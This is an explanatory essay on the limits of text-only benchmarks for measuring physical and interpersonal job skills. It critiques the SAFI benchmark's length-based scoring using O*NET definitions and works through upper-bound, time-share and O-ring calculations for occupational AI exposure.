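# What text-only benchmarks can and cannot say about physical and interpersonal job skills

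## Job skills and the written tests used to measure them

A language model can explain how to operate a crane without having operated one. Given a description of a lift, it can work out whether the load is within the crane's capacity, list the checks to make beforehand and identify the control that raises the hook. The duties listed on My Next Move's *Crane & Tower Operators*, a page for people choosing a career, include checking load weights against lifting capacities, inspecting and adjusting the machinery, and moving levers, pedals and dials to lift and place the load. Checking a weight against a capacity is arithmetic, which can be done in writing once somebody has supplied the weight. But the operator has to move the levers in a cab, with a real load on the cable. Workers on the ground often guide the operator by hand signals or radio, according to the Department of Energy's *Crane and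 Tower Operator*, and the operator has to respond as they signal.

A single task can therefore have up to three parts. The text part is whatever people can present and answer in writing, such as diagnosis, planning or drafting. The physical part requires sensing, moving or handling things in a real place. The interactive part depends on another person's responses as they happen. These parts can overlap. Following a hand signal is physical because the crane operator has to see it, and interactive because the signal is another person's response. Haggling by typed message is also interactive, but it happens entirely in text.

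A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Many current models also accept images and speech, and some operate software. A text-only benchmark uses only written prompts and written answers, which people or software score to measure what a model can do. The model's only information about the situation comes from the prompt, so if a load has shifted on its hook, the model has that fact only if someone wrote it there.

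Researchers have begun to build text-only benchmarks for job skills. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) wrote text prompts for each of 35 skills listed in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to produce their Skill Automation Feasibility Index (SAFI). They state that the prompts leave out the physical, embodied and real-time interactive sides of a skill.

### How O*NET describes work

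Most research on AI and jobs uses O*NET's vocabulary. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed methods for measuring AI's effect on work across all occupations, and 16 of their 19 core studies used O*NET data. The database covers more than 900 occupations and describes each one in several ways, some about the work and some about the worker.

The most specific descriptions of the work are task statements, such as the crane operator's duty to check load weights. O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 of them, each belonging to one occupation. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of the workers surveyed call it relevant to their job and its average importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale. The rest are "supplemental". Work activities are broader descriptions that several occupations can share, and they come in generalized, intermediate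 and detailed layers. Analysts derive the detailed layer from information about tasks, according to the National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010). The intermediate layer has 332 activities, and some of the studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed match people's conversations with chatbots to these activities.

Skills and abilities describe the worker. An earlier version of O*NET's website called skills "developed capacities", and O*NET's *Abilities* file describes abilities as enduring attributes of a person that influence performance. Roughly, pump repair is a skill a mechanic learns, and hand steadiness is a more lasting ability that affects how easily the mechanic can do the repair.

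| Kind | Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Essential | 10 | Active Listening, Reading Comprehension, Mathematics |
| Skills | Social | 6 | Persuasion, Negotiation |
| Skills | Technical | 11 | Operation and Control, Repairing, Programming |
| Skills | Systems | 3 | Systems Analysis |
| Skills | Resource management | 4 | Time Management |
| Skills | Complex problem solving | 1 | Complex Problem Solving |
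| Abilities | Cognitive | 21 | Deductive Reasoning, Written Comprehension |
| Abilities | Psychomotor | 10 | Manual Dexterity, Reaction Time |
| Abilities | Physical | 9 | Stamina, Static Strength |
| Abilities | Sensory | 12 | Hearing Sensitivity, Depth Perception |

O*NET lists 35 skills and 52 abilities. It kept all the skills in one file until a May 2026 release, which split them into *Essential Skills*, with ten, and *Transferable Skills*, with 25. The counts match the file sizes. Each file has two ratings per item for each of 910 occupations, which gives 18,200 rows for the essential skills, 45,500 for the transferable skills and 94,640 for the abilities.

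The two ratings are importance, from 1 to 5, and level, from 0 to 7. Importance is how much a skill matters to an occupation, and level is how much of it the occupation requires. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with speaking, which is important for lawyers and paralegals alike, though lawyers need a higher level of it. To make the scales easier to compare, O*NET converts both to a range of 0 to 100:

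S = (O − L) / (H − L) × 100

O is the original rating, and L and H are the lowest and highest values the scale allows. An importance rating of 3 becomes 50, because 3 is halfway between 1 and 5. On the converted level scale, speaking is rated 70 for lawyers and 54 for paralegals.

Analysts assign these ratings for skills. In a sample from O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), eight analysts rated the work of farm equipment mechanics. They gave Active Listening an average importance of 3.12 and a level of 3.00, and Persuasion an importance of 2.38 and a level of 2.25. They were judging what the job requires, not how well any mechanic performed. This distinction is easy to miss when a benchmark also reports its results from 0 to 100. A 70 for lawyers' speaking is the amount of skill the occupation requires, so it isn't comparable to a benchmark score of 70, which would be a mark for a set of answers.

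### Why economists want measures of skills

Economists who study AI often measure an occupation's exposure, meaning how far a technology could perform or speed up its tasks. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss. Many studies score elements of work, such as tasks or skills, and then combine the scores into a figure for each occupation.

Skills are useful for this purpose because the same ones recur across occupations. A study could test a model on 35 skills, weight the results by O*NET's importance and level ratings, and produce a figure for each of the 910 rated occupations, whereas a task-by-task study has to judge nearly 19,000 statements, each tied to one occupation. Workers also train in skills and take them to new jobs, so a ranking of skills looks more useful than a ranking of tasks for planning a retraining programme. Jadhav and Danve also criticise earlier work for relying on expert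 opinion, employer surveys or theoretical indices, and say that few studies had tested language models directly against the standard list of skills.

This approach saves work by using one score per skill across occupations. A single score for Persuasion, for example, would enter the figures for both fundraisers and trial lawyers. But a mistake about what that score measures would then affect every occupation in which persuasion counts, so it matters what the official definitions include.

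### Three definitions and what writing can carry

O*NET's *Active Listening* entry lists four things a listener does, including "taking time to understand the points being made" and "asking questions as appropriate". A written test can cover much of these two, because a prompt can include a transcript and the model can summarise the speaker's points and draft a sensible question. If the test ends after one answer, though, it doesn't check whether the model can use the reply to its question. The other two are giving people full attention while they speak and "not interrupting at inappropriate times". A transcript arrives complete, so there are no pauses to misjudge and nobody to interrupt. O*NET's examples of the skill range from taking a customer's order to answering inquiries about credit references to serving as a judge in a complex legal disagreement. The credit inquiries could arrive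 by email, in which case the text part might be nearly the whole task, but a judge in a courtroom has to follow speech at the speed people talk.

O*NET defines *Persuasion* as "Persuading others to change their minds or behavior", and its examples are soliciting donations for a charity, convincing a supervisor to buy new office equipment and changing a jury's opinion in a complex case. A model can write the appeal, choose the arguments and anticipate objections, but the definition requires an effect on other people, which a good written answer doesn't establish. Even when the task is entirely text, as with a fundraising letter, whether it persuaded anyone depends on whether its readers gave. A grader can judge the letter persuasive without being persuaded or resembling the people who would receive it. For the supervisor and the jury, a written answer also leaves out a speaker's ability to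 change course when an argument isn't working.

O*NET's *Browse by Transferable Skills* defines Operation and Control as "Controlling operations of equipment or systems". A person can explain in writing which setting to choose, the order of steps and the reasons for them, but controlling equipment also involves making a change, observing what the machine does and correcting, which can't be done in writing. How much this matters depends on the equipment. O*NET's example at level 2 is finding the setting on an office printer for printing on both sides of the paper. At level 4 it is adjusting the speed of assembly line equipment to suit the product, and at level 6 it is controlling aircraft approach and landing at a large airport during a busy period. Written instructions cover nearly all of the printer task, but a written plan for the aircraft could be out of date before anyone finished reading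 it.

Some technical skills aren't physical, and some social skills don't require interaction. Programming, one of the 11 technical skills, produces text. Much of troubleshooting, which O*NET defines as finding the causes of operating errors and deciding what to do about them, can also be done in writing if someone else has observed the symptoms. Repairing can't be done in writing, because its definition includes using the needed tools.

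### Dexterity, reaction time and hearing

Crane operators rely on some abilities that are not among the 35 skills. In O*NET's *Browse by Abilities*, Manual Dexterity is the psychomotor ability to move the hands quickly to grasp, manipulate or assemble objects. Reaction Time, also psychomotor, is the ability to respond quickly with a hand, finger or foot when a signal appears. Hearing Sensitivity is the sensory ability to detect sounds and tell apart those that differ in pitch and loudness. Depth Perception is also a sensory ability, and O*NET's level 4 example of it is moving materials by crane from a truck bed to the ground.

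A benchmark can cover all 35 skills without testing dexterity, reaction time or hearing, because those abilities are not on the list of skills. Adding prompts for the 52 abilities would not help much. Text can test several of the 21 cognitive ones, such as Deductive Reasoning and Written Comprehension, but a written question about Manual Dexterity would test only what a model knows about dexterity.

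The omission is hard to notice because a prompt can describe what a worker would have to perceive. O*NET's level 4 example for Hearing Sensitivity is diagnosing what is wrong with a car engine from its sound. A benchmark could turn this into a written troubleshooting question by stating that the engine knocks when cold and goes quiet as it warms. Someone has already listened to the engine, picked out the relevant sound and named it. The model still has to diagnose the fault from the description, which may be difficult but is not the task in O*NET's example.

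O*NET's abilities describe human bodies, and it seems that a machine could do the same job without them. An automated crane does not need foot coordination, and a vibration sensor might do better than a mechanic's ear. A model's lack of hands therefore does not rule out a machine doing the job. But the job still requires some way to sense the load and move it, and a written answer is not evidence of how well that would work.

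### Construct validity

These examples share a problem of construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. A test can leave out part of the skill, as a written test of driving leaves out steering. It can also measure something else. If graders favour long answers, a test of persuasion becomes partly a test of length. Adding more questions of the same kind fixes neither fault, although it may make the score more stable.

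The validity of a test score depends on the claim drawn from it as well as on the questions. Suppose a model correctly answers nearly all of a hundred well-made questions about load charts, rigging and wind limits. The test may be an excellent measure of knowledge about lifting. But publishing the same result as a score for Operation and Control extends the claim to operating levers, controlling a moving load and correcting errors as they occur, none of which the test included.

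## From a skill to a prompt to a score

Jadhav and Danve's SAFI includes a score for each of the 35 skills on O*NET's list, including Operation and Control. They published it in April 2026 with a ranking of the skills and advice on retraining. Starting from each skill's one-line definition, they wrote prompts, collected answers from language models and had a program score them. The results depend heavily on how that program awards points.

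### Prompts and answers

Jadhav and Danve wrote 263 prompts, an average of seven to eight per skill. Some technical skills had only three, while the content skills, an O*NET group that includes Mathematics, Reading Comprehension and Active Listening, had ten each. The writer of each prompt has to choose a situation, supply the facts and decide what the model should produce. A handful of prompts can cover only a small part of a skill as broad as Persuasion, and Jadhav and Danve list the small number of prompts as a limitation of their study.

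Four language models answered the prompts: Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Mistral Large from Mistral AI, Qwen 2.5 72B from Alibaba and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. This produced 1,052 answers, four for each of the 263 prompts, so each model answered each prompt once. Repeating the prompts would have shown how much each model's answers vary by chance.

### The averaging formula

The program gave each answer a score from 0 to 10, based on four signals in the text. The signals include the answer's length, its structural markers (visible signs of organisation) and its use of reasoning keywords. A skill's SAFI is the average of these scores across all its prompts and all four models, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

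SAFI = 10 × T / (M × N)

T is the total of the scores for that skill, M is the number of models and N is the number of prompts. Here is an invented example for a skill with three prompts:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 24 |
| Prompt 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Prompt 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 22 |

The total is 72. Dividing by 12 answers gives an average of 6, and the skill's SAFI is 60.

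Now suppose the third prompt can be answered correctly in one line, and all four models do so. If each answer loses three points for being short, the total falls to 60 and the SAFI drops ten points to 50, although no model has made a mistake. With ten prompts, the same loss would lower the SAFI by only three points, so skills with few prompts are the most sensitive to how any one prompt is written.

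### Machines above people

| Skill or group | SAFI |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.2 |
| Programming | 71.8 |
| Technical skills, average | 62.1 |
| Social skills, average | 57.3 |
| Reading Comprehension | 45.5 |
| Active Listening | 42.2 |

Mathematics has the highest score of the 35 skills and Active Listening the lowest. The technical skills average higher than the social ones, even though many of them involve equipment. WorkBC, the British Columbia government's employment service, uses the same names for these skills. Its definitions include watching gauges and dials to make sure a machine is working (Operation Monitoring), installing machines or wiring (Installation) and doing routine maintenance (Equipment Maintenance).

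Programming, which is done in text, raises the technical average, but not by much. If 62.1 is a simple average of 11 skills, the total is 683.1 points, and subtracting Programming's 71.8 leaves the other ten with an average of about 61. If the average instead weighted skills by their number of prompts, and Programming had, for example, ten prompts while each of the others had three, the others would average about 59. That is still above the average for the social skills.

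These scores are not evidence that a language model is better at repairing a pump than at negotiating. Jadhav and Danve say that a high score for Operation and Control reflects a model's ability to discuss the thinking involved, not to operate machinery. They also call SAFI an "upper-bound proxy" for the text part of each skill, but this way of scoring may not meet the conditions needed for a score to be an upper limit.

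### How an answer earns points

The program does not check facts, as Jadhav and Danve acknowledge. A long answer with clear headings and plenty of reasoning words could outscore a correct one-line answer even if it gets a crane's load limit wrong.

Jadhav and Danve chose this method to avoid the biases of having another language model grade the answers, which is the usual alternative. A month earlier, in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) had tested two models as graders of student work. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in slang and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker, without changing its content. They instructed the models to ignore style. On essays, Llama 3.3 70B still deducted an average of 1.90 points out of ten from the informal versions,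 and Qwen 2.5 72B deducted 1.20. In mathematics and programming, the penalties were small and most were not statistically significant.

This is a good reason to be wary of model graders for persuasive letters, where style and content are hard to separate, but a weaker reason to avoid them for mathematics and code. Even so, the models did not grade especially well overall. Jadhav and colleagues found that the models' marks correlated with human marks at only 0.32 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

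Model graders can also favour length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as graders, and three tended to choose answers padded with filler. But the same three chose the complete answer over a shortened one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise missing content to some extent. Claude, Anthropic's model, slightly favoured the unpadded answers and still picked the complete version 96% of the time. A program that counts words would choose the longer text in both tests.

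Essay-scoring software has had this problem for decades. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service, scores essays for the Graduate Record Examination, a test for postgraduate admission. It scores development and organisation by counting an essay's paragraphs and measuring their average length. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, calls such measures proxies, which may accompany good writing but can also be found in writing that isn't good. He and three students built a program that generated nonsense essays full of long, rare words, and he submitted 38 of them to a practice version of the examination. E-rater gave 16 of them the top mark of 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

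Another of Perelman's examples is closer to SAFI, since there is no reason to think that its four models were trying to fool the scoring program. He reports that several early scoring programs gave the Gettysburg Address, Lincoln's 271-word speech of 1863, only 2s and 3s. The speech is a good text, but it lost marks because it was short. Length may also be a worse proxy for quality in SAFI than in an essay exam, where candidates all write an essay on the same question, because SAFI compares answers to different prompts and some skills may call for shorter answers.

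### Low scores for listening and reading

Prompt difficulty provides a check on the scoring. If the scores measured success, models should score lower on hard prompts than on easy ones, but hard prompts averaged 61.0 and easy prompts 53.2. Jadhav and Danve call this an artefact of their scoring method. It probably arises because harder prompts lead models to write longer and more elaborate answers.

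The low scores for Active Listening and Reading Comprehension may be artefacts too. This is an inference from how the scoring works; Jadhav and Danve treat the scores as a real weakness of language models. Good answers to listening and reading prompts are often short. If a prompt asks what a complaining customer wants, one sentence may be enough, and a summary should be shorter than the text it summarises.

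Listeners also ask questions, and a good question is usually brief. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) presents 304 prompts for which a short answer is best. Some are vague openings such as "it doesn't work", and the ideal reply is a short request for clarification, such as "What do you need help with?" An attentive listener would reply this way, but the reply would earn few points under a scoring method that rewards length and structure.

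When models answer mathematical problems, they usually show their working, which adds length, ordered steps and reasoning words whether or not the final answer is right. This may explain why Mathematics scored highest even though the answer to a problem is often a single number.

Jadhav and Danve explain the Active Listening result differently. They argue that listening at work involves emotional intelligence, inference from context and the interpretation of nonverbal cues, which text-based models are not designed to capture. This may be a good reason to expect models to have trouble on the job, but the nonverbal part cannot explain a low score on written prompts, which contained no tone of voice or facial expressions for a model to miss. A written prompt can test inference from context, but the scoring program did not check whether the model had inferred correctly. The explanation fits Reading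 Comprehension even less well, because language models are built to read text and answer in text.

The four models may really have answered the listening prompts badly. The gap between hard and easy prompts is 7.8 points, about a quarter of the 31-point gap between Mathematics and Active Listening. Even if the mathematics prompts were mostly hard and the listening prompts mostly easy, that would probably explain only part of the difference. Models also tend to add unnecessary text to short answers, as Borisov and colleagues found, and this could offset some of the points lost to brevity.

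Researchers could find out by checking whether the answers are correct, since Jadhav and Danve have released all 1,052. They could also compare answers of similar length across skills. Without such a check, the low scores are weak evidence that listening is hard for language models, even when listening only means reading a transcript.

### The "capability-demand inversion"

Jadhav and Danve then combine SAFI with the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset on how people use Claude, covering 17,998 tasks in 756 occupations. They use this to estimate how concentrated each skill is in occupations where people already use AI a lot. They conclude that models perform worst on the skills most in demand in those occupations, which they call a "capability-demand inversion". Their explanation is that workers in jobs full of reading, writing and talking use AI as an aid but still supply the central skills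 themselves.

The pattern could be due to chance. Across the 35 skills, the correlation between SAFI scores and concentration in AI-exposed jobs is −0.196 (p = 0.26). The negative sign fits an inversion, but if there were no relationship, chance would still produce a correlation at least this strong about a quarter of the time. With 35 skills, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.33 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.50 to 0.15, so the data are compatible with a moderate inversion, no relationship, or a slight tendency the other way.

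Jadhav and Danve include listening and reading among the skills that are highly valued at work but weak in models. If the scoring problem makes those scores too low because good answers are short, correcting them would weaken the negative correlation and might remove it.

People may well use AI mainly as an aid, whether or not this correlation holds up. Jadhav and Danve report that 78.7% of the interactions in the usage data were augmentation, where a person works with the model, rather than automation, where the person hands over the task. The figure comes from usage records and does not depend on SAFI. But it reflects how people used one company's model, and it does not show which skills the model was good at.

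Jadhav and Danve use SAFI scores in their advice on retraining. They sort skills into four groups by SAFI score and AI exposure, which here means how strongly a skill is linked to jobs where people use AI. Operation and Control, Troubleshooting and Equipment Maintenance fall into a group with moderate or high scores and low exposure, which they call an "upskilling window". For this group, they recommend that trade schools start teaching AI-assisted troubleshooting. The scores that place these skills in the group come from written answers about machines, which the program did not check for errors. The advice may still be sensible, since a technician could use a written diagnosis. Jadhav and Danve describe the four groups as a way to interpret their findings, not as a prediction of who will lose work.

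### Older models with similar scores

The four models, which Jadhav and Danve describe as "frontier" models, are well behind the best as of late 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. The best model scores 173. The table gives figures for three of the four models, taken from Epoch AI's *Llama 3.3 70B*, *Qwen2.5-72B* and *Gemini 2.5 Flash (Jun 2025)*.

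| Model | Released | Index | Rank at release | Current rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 126 | 12th of 83 | 176th of 247 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 127 | 6th of 75 | 173rd of 248 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 141 | 9th of 123 | 118th of 242 |

A low SAFI score therefore cannot show that current models lack a skill. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3.3 70B answers 47% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while the best model answers 97%.

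The four models in SAFI have overall scores within 3.6 points of each other. Jadhav and Danve suggest that leading models may have converged on similar abilities, in which case workforce planners would not need to follow every new release. But benchmarks that check answers show larger differences. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B gets 42% right, while Epoch AI reports 63% for Qwen2.5-72B. The comparison is imperfect, because SAFI's 3.6-point difference is across all 35 skills and its mathematics prompts may be much easier. Still, models that write answers of similar length and layout would get similar SAFI scores even if some were right far more often than others.

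Jadhav and Danve plan to repeat the benchmark twice a year. They write that a rise in Active Listening from 42 to 65 within 18 months would change the outlook for policy. Under the current scoring, a new model could produce much of that rise by writing longer and more structured answers. Among the 76 models that Borisov and colleagues tested, the typical amount of unnecessary text differed about tenfold. A newer model that answered the listening prompts more accurately and in fewer words could score lower than the four tested so far.

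## When a text score is an upper limit, and when it is not

Suppose a language model correctly answers 90% of a set of written questions about faulty boilers. One conclusion is that the model is good at the text part of boiler repair, meaning it can usually name the fault if somebody writes down the symptoms. A stronger conclusion is that a machine relying on this model could complete at most 90% of repairs, since it would misdiagnose the other 10%. An even stronger conclusion is that the score limits how far the model could change the occupation of heating technician.

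People often treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence. A good test is enough to support a claim about written diagnosis. A limit on completed repairs also depends on how the diagnosis fits with the rest of the repair. A limit on the occupation depends on how technicians spend their time and whether firms keep organising the work the same way. Jadhav and Danve call SAFI an upper bound for the text part of a skill, but a reader could easily take it as a limit on the whole skill or on the jobs that use it.

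### Three chances and one limit

A heating technician visits a house where the boiler has stopped working. The text part of the task is working out the fault from the symptoms and the manual, the physical part is replacing the failed component, and the interactive part is finding out from the owner what happened and agreeing on the repair. Suppose a machine attempts 100 such visits and gets the text part right on 90, the physical part on 50 and the interactive part on 80.

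It can't complete more than 50 visits, because it replaces the component on only 50. The same reasoning works for any numbers. If a task succeeds only when all its parts succeed, its chance of success is at most the smallest of their chances:

P(all three succeed) ≤ min(0.9, 0.5, 0.8) = 0.5

How many visits the machine actually completes depends on whether its failures fall on the same visits.

| How the failures fall | Completed visits out of 100 |
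|---|---|
| The text and interactive failures all fall on visits where the physical part fails too | 50 |
| The failures are independent | 36 |
| No two failures fall on the same visit | 20 |

The middle figure is the product of the three chances (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36). The lowest is for the case where every failure spoils a different visit, so 10 + 50 + 20 = 80 of the 100 visits fail and 20 remain.

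Any of these could be realistic. An old, badly installed boiler may be hard to diagnose, repair and explain to its owner, which would move the result towards 50. But a cracked heat exchanger can be easy to identify and difficult to replace, while a loose wire can be hard to find and easy to fix, and a mix of such faults would lower the result. Multiplying the chances therefore assumes that the three parts are independent, and checking this would take results for all three on the same visits.

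A text-only benchmark gives only the 0.9, which means the machine will complete at most 90% of visits. It might complete none if it can't replace a component. A high text score therefore rules out very little. A low score would rule out much more, since a machine that diagnoses only 20% of faults correctly can't complete more than 20% of visits, however good its hands are. But a low score can also come from a bad test, as may have happened with SAFI's scores for listening and reading.

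The calculation also needs a success rate, such as the share of faults the model diagnoses correctly. SAFI can't replace the 0.9 because it is an average of points rather than a success rate.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A score of 0.9 is an upper limit only if the model's real chance of getting the text part right on the job is 0.9 or lower. If the test overstates the model's ability, the limit is still true but higher than necessary. The limit may be false if the test understates that ability, and a machine could then exceed it.

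A model scores higher when the prompt supplies all the facts, because somebody else has already done the observing, as with the written description of a knocking engine. On a real visit, much of the difficulty is knowing what to check, such as whether the boiler's return pipe is cold. If a model diagnoses the fault correctly 90% of the time when it has the decisive facts and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and it gets those facts on 70% of visits, its real success rate in diagnosis is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

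SAFI provides weak evidence of this effect. Within programming, Jadhav and Danve report the highest scores on self-contained tasks, such as writing a function or a database query, and the lowest on tasks that had ambiguous specifications or required reasoning across several files. But their program gives extra credit for functional code, which would favour prompts that ask for a function, and the self-contained tasks may have been easier in other ways too.

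Prompts can also be harder than the job. A benchmark meant to separate good models from mediocre ones will use unusual faults, but many real calls are about a flat thermostat battery or a closed valve. A model that diagnoses 60% of the unusual faults might be right on 95% of ordinary calls, so its benchmark score would not be an upper limit on its performance in the job. A benchmark that allows only one attempt is also harder than the job, where a technician who suspects a sensor can swap it, see that the boiler still fails and think again. If a model gets 60% of faults right at the first attempt and half of the rest at the second, it gets 80% right overall.

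The upper limit is too high if the grader is lenient and too low if the grader marks down correct answers.

Weak models and poor prompting also set the upper limit too low. Jadhav and Danve gave all four models identical prompts with the same settings. This makes the comparison fair, but a firm that wanted good diagnoses would try different instructions, attach the manual and have the model check its work. An upper limit should be the best score that the best available model can reach under realistic conditions. SAFI instead averages four older models. In Mathematics, Llama scored 82 and Gemini 58, and the published SAFI is 73.2, so one of the tested models had already exceeded what is meant to be an upper limit.

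Old results can stay in use for years. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) presented a widely cited set of exposure scores, which reflect what a language model could help with in early 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traced what happened to those scores. Studies published as late as 2026 still build on them.

SAFI's prompts supply the facts, which tends to raise scores, while its age, its averaging and its treatment of short answers tend to lower them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so a SAFI score may be above or below what a good model could do with the text part of a skill.

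### Success without the text part

Even a perfect test does not set an upper limit on success at the whole task if a machine can succeed without the text part. For example, the technician might wrongly blame a valve but fix the heating by replacing the whole assembly, which includes the sensor that had really failed. Or the owner might mention that the oil tank is empty, so nobody needs a diagnosis. If enough visits go like this, the success rate for repairs can be higher than the success rate for diagnosis. Counting a visit as a success only if the diagnosis was right would restore the limit. That definition is stricter than "the heating works", but some owners might agree with it because a wrong diagnosis can make them pay for parts they didn't need.

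The limit also applies only when the system that took the test does the whole task by itself. A technician who uses the model as an adviser can catch its mistakes. If the model is right 60% of the time and the technician corrects three quarters of its errors, they reach the right diagnosis 90% of the time, so the model's score doesn't limit what the two achieve together. Most of the use that Jadhav and Danve report is of this collaborative kind. Two machines can also share the work, with a language model planning the repair and a separate controller moving a robot's arm. The chance of success on each part then has to come from the system that performs it.

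A machine may also achieve the same result without using language. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, though it cannot answer written questions about heating. Some robots learn movements without language, so a language model's test score is not an upper limit on what they can do.

### Adding up a technician's time

Claims about whole jobs usually rest on a different calculation, a sum weighted by time. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, write it as

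A = π₁a₁ + π₂a₂ + … + πₙaₙ

Here π is the share of working time spent on each task, a is that task's AI exposure score, and A is the occupation's score. A hypothetical heating technician spends 20% of the day on text work, such as looking up fault codes and writing reports and quotes. If a model can do all of the text work but none of the other work, the text work scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the job scores 0.2.

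Multiplying the parts, as for a single repair, would give the same technician's job a score of zero, because the model can't do the physical part. Both scores are correct, because the product measures whether the model could do the job alone, while the sum measures how much of a person's time it could save if the person does the rest.

It is easy to turn the time saved into output. Suppose the technician completes four repairs in an eight-hour day. Each takes 120 minutes, of which 24 are text work. If a model did the text work perfectly and instantly, each repair would take 96 minutes and the technician could complete five a day, an increase of 25%. If s is the share of time spent on text work and the model makes that work k times as fast, then

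output per hour, compared with before = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

| Speed of the text work | Increase in output per hour when s = 20% |
|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 11% |
| Ten times as fast | 22% |
| Instant | 25% |

No improvement in the model can take the increase above 25%, because the other 96 minutes remain. The limit depends on the share of time spent on text work, not on any test score.

The same arithmetic applies to a robot in a real motor factory. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that one operator spent about 319 seconds per motor running a machine that dips circuit boards, soldering motor cables by hand and inspecting the finished motors. Soldering took 162.8 of those seconds. When a robot did the soldering, this stage took 160 to 176 seconds, so its throughput rose by 81% to 99%. But making a whole motor takes 3,196.6 seconds, and the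 estimated gain for the full process was only 4.7% to 5.2%. Soldering was about 5.1% of the total time, so even instant soldering would have raised output by no more than 5.4%. These estimates are based on the sum of all the stage times. If the stages run at the same time, speeding up one stage could raise output by more if it is the slowest, but otherwise might not raise it at all.

The technician's 25% limit depends on the estimated share of time spent on text work. If the true share were 30%, the limit would be 43%. O*NET is little help in estimating this share because its surveys record how often workers do a task, not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi therefore assume that every task in an occupation takes equally long each time, so a two-minute log entry and a four-hour installation would count the same if the technician did both daily. They acknowledge that this may give too little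 weight to long tasks that workers do rarely. The exposure scores in the sum are also uncertain. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 scoring rules, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

The real gain can fall below the limit for several reasons. One is that workers may take some of the saved time as a break. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports from a survey that the time users saved with generative AI let them increase the share of their working day spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points. Extra leisure benefits workers but doesn't increase the number of repairs they complete.

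The cases a model can't handle may also be the slow ones. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that a success rate on routine cases does not show how much labour the remaining cases take. Suppose the technician writes ten reports a week. Nine are routine and take ten minutes each, and the tenth, for an insurance dispute, takes 90 minutes. A model that handles the nine routine reports succeeds on 90% of them all but saves only half the writing time. If all the technician's text work followed this pattern, output per hour would rise by 11%, not 25%.

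The order of the work also matters. A technician may read a fault code, open the casing, look up a part, fit it and note a measurement, so the text work comes in short pieces between physical steps. To hand each piece to a model, the technician has to stop, describe the situation and then check the reply. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that the steps AI carries out tend to be consecutive, and that AI does fewer of the steps suited to it in jobs where those steps are scattered among others. A job with all its paperwork at the end of the day could therefore gain more from AI than one with the same amount spread through the day.

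### When one weak part spoils the product

The time-weighted sum treats the value of each task as independent of how well the others are done. This is false for a repair, where an excellent diagnosis is worth little if the new pump leaks. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents an economic model of this kind of work. The model is named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components.

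In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks, and each has a quality q between 0 and 1. Quality is the share of the product's full value that survives the task on average. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or one who always takes 5% off its value. Leaving out the capital that the firm uses, the expected value is

value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

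Small differences in quality compound across tasks. If each of ten tasks is done at a quality of 0.95, the product keeps 60% of its value, compared with 90% if each is done at 0.99.

The example of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 is a small O-ring process, and its value is 0.36 if mistakes are independent, as Kremer assumes. Improving the text part from 0.9 to 1 would raise this only to 0.40, whereas improving the physical part from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise it to 0.43. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. This matters for language models because they can easily produce a lot of text, such as twenty alternative diagnoses, but that text can't make up for a badly fitted pump.

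The O-ring model has so far seemed to tighten the 25% limit, but it can also break it, because a worker who no longer has to do one task can do the others better. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, where the quality of each task depends on the time it gets. They call the result the "focus" mechanism. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas works through the algebra. With h hours and n equal tasks, each task gets h/n hours. If machines take over k tasks, each remaining task gets h/(n − k) hours.

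Suppose the technician has five equal tasks, one of which is text work. When an AI model takes over the text work at the same quality, each of the other four tasks goes from 20% of the day to 25%. In the economic model, quality rises in proportion to time, so each of those tasks is done 25% better. Because the qualities multiply, the same number of repairs is now worth (5/4)⁴, or about 2.4 times, as much. The 25% limit therefore applies to how many more repairs the technician could complete at unchanged quality, not to the total value of the repairs.

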